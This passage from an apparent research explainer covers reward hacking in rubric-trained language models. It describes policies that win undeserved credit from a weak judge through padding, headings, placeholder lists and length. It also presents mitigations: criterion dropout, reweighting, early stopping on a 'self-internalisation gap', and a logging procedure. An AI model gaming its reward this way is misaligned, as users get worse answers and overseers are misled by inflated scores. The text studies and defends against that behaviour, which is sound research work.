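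Dropout mostly improved the substance of the answers. At step 600, the 8B medical model trained with 50% dropout met 44.0% of criteria on taking the user's context into account, compared with 31.3% without dropout. For communication, the category closest to the user-facing criteria, it met 35.9% with dropout and 35.4% without. Dropout seems to have kept the answers from degenerating into headings and placeholder lists, but not to have made them noticeably better to read.

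Criterion dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. When the researchers extended training to two passes through the data, the model with dropout kept its advantage.

In the 8B medical runs, criterion dropout no longer seemed to help at 60%. It scored 27.7, half a point below no dropout. The researchers think the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. That is plausible, but half a point is well within the variation between repeated runs, so the result is better evidence that 60% dropout doesn't help than that it is harmful.

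### Reweighting instead of removing

POW3R takes nearly the opposite approach and gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. The variance of the verdicts is 0.25 if 8 of 16 answers meet a criterion, but about 0.06 if 15 do. A criterion that splits the answers evenly gives the policy more information about how to improve, so emphasising it should speed up learning.

*Rubric Dropout* tested this on the 8B medical model. The reference judge's score averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 under ordinary training, and was lower at every checkpoint compared. The training judge also gave slightly more undeserved credit. The paper suggests that a policy still learning a trick uses it in only some of its answers, so the criterion it is exploiting has a high variance and gets extra weight.

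The researchers tested only part of POW3R. They left out its balancing of categories, because the rubrics had no category labels, and its smoothing of weights over time. Yu and colleagues also kept the criteria that best separated the answers, and their model improved, but they used a stronger judge and gave the most weight to an answer that a program could check. Emphasising differences between answers may be safe only when the model can't easily produce those differences with a trick.

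### Knowing when to stop

Stopping at the right time would have worked better than dropout. In all six rows of the dropout table, the best score of the run without dropout was higher than the late-training average of every dropout run. The 8B science model peaked at 67.5% without dropout, ten points above the 57.4% it averaged late in training with half the criteria dropped. Taking the best of about thirty measurements slightly inflates the peak, but that can't explain a ten-point gap. Dropout is mainly useful when a developer might miss the peak.

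The training judge's score can't reveal the peak if it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses no judge at all, the *self-internalisation gap*. It measures how much the policy's answers still depend on seeing the rubric:

1. At a checkpoint, give the policy 300 test questions with the rubric included in its instructions, and have it write ten answers to each.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each answer when it can see the rubric. Take the logarithm and average over tokens to get $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$.
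3. Do the same for the same answers with the rubric removed, to get $\ell^{\text{question}}$.
4. Average the difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{question}}-\ell^{\text{rubric}}\right).$$

Suppose the policy gives each token a typical probability of 0.50 when it sees the rubric and 0.40 when it doesn't. Then $\Delta=\ln(0.40/0.50)=-0.22$. If training raises the second probability to 0.46, $\Delta$ rises to −0.08. Without the rubric, the policy now writes more as it would with it. When $\Delta$ stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria, and any further gain in the training judge's score is suspect.

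In each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. Correlations this high are common between two quantities that both rise during training, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. $\Delta$ and the reference judges' score peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. With the weak judge, both peaked midway through training, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

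The signal also worked for larger policies trained on medical questions with the weak judge. It peaked at the same step as the reference score for the 7B and 14B models, and 75 steps before it for the 32B model. Stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of reference score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training judge's score was highest. The gains are small because the reference scores in these runs fell only slightly after their peaks. The signal would help far more in a run like the 8B science one, but nobody has tested it there.

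Mahmoud and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. In medicine, the reference judges' scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so the gap didn't close because those answers got worse. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the weak-judge run's best score without it. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

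### A gap that closes on a bad rubric

The signal measures progress towards what the rubric rewards, so it probably can't detect a fault in the rubric. If a rubric rewards padding, the policy will pad its answers when given the rubric, and closing the gap means learning to pad without it.

This appears to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge. The gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet at that checkpoint, judges who hadn't seen the rubric mostly preferred the base model. Mahmoud and colleagues don't connect these two results, but together they suggest that the signal can miss the same kind of failure that a better judge misses.

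A reference judge that marks against the same rubric has this blind spot too, though it can still detect undeserved credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least twenty times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is too expensive to mark every training answer but affordable for a few hundred answers every 20 steps. Measuring the self-internalisation gap avoids that expense but requires generating 3,000 answers at each checkpoint.

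Finding a fault in the rubric requires comparing checkpoints without it. Model judges can do this cheaply, whereas users are slow to recruit. With 100 choices between two checkpoints, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. It therefore makes sense to run comparisons with model judges often and recruit users only for a few promising checkpoints.

### A procedure for a training run

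Before training, set aside about 300 questions and record the base model's results on every measure below. Check again after 10 and 25 steps, then every 25 steps. The early checks matter because answers can get much worse within the first 50 steps, as they did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

At each check, log:

- the median length, and the share of answers that reach the output limit;
- the number of factual claims and the number that are false, on a sample of answers;
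- the training judge's and the reference judge's scores, with required criteria listed separately;
- how often judges without the rubric prefer the checkpoint to the base model.

Researchers should also ask users for their judgement at two or three checkpoints. People who compare two answers tend to favour the longer one, so some users should get a single answer from a randomly chosen model (the base model or the checkpoint) and be asked later whether it helped. An expert should check the facts in a sample of the same answers.

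Logging length alongside the score would have given an early warning in the strong-judge medical run. OpenAI's length adjustment reduces the run's HealthBench gain from 9.6 points to 1.4, and the adjusted score showed no lasting improvement after step 125.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while the reference judge's stalls or falls | Undeserved credit | Return to the reference judge's peak. Use a better judge, and split criteria that contain several requirements. Consider dropout if training continues. |
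| Both judges' scores rise, but judges without the rubric increasingly prefer the base model | A fault in the rubric | Stop and rewrite the rubric. A better judge or dropout won't fix it. |
| False claims increase, but their share of all claims is steady | Longer answers | Remove criteria for optional facts, or raise the price of length. |
| Answers get shorter and fewer meet the required criteria | Too high a price for length | Lower the price, or apply it only to answers that meet those criteria. |
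| More answers reach the output limit | Runaway length | Return to an earlier checkpoint and add a penalty. Don't trust scores for answers that break off. |
| Users prefer the checkpoint, but judges without the rubric prefer the base model | Judges that penalise length too heavily, or users who miss errors | Go by the expert's fact check. If the facts are sound, give more weight to the users. |

If users do better with the base model than with any checkpoint, the developer should keep the base model, however high the rubric scores are.
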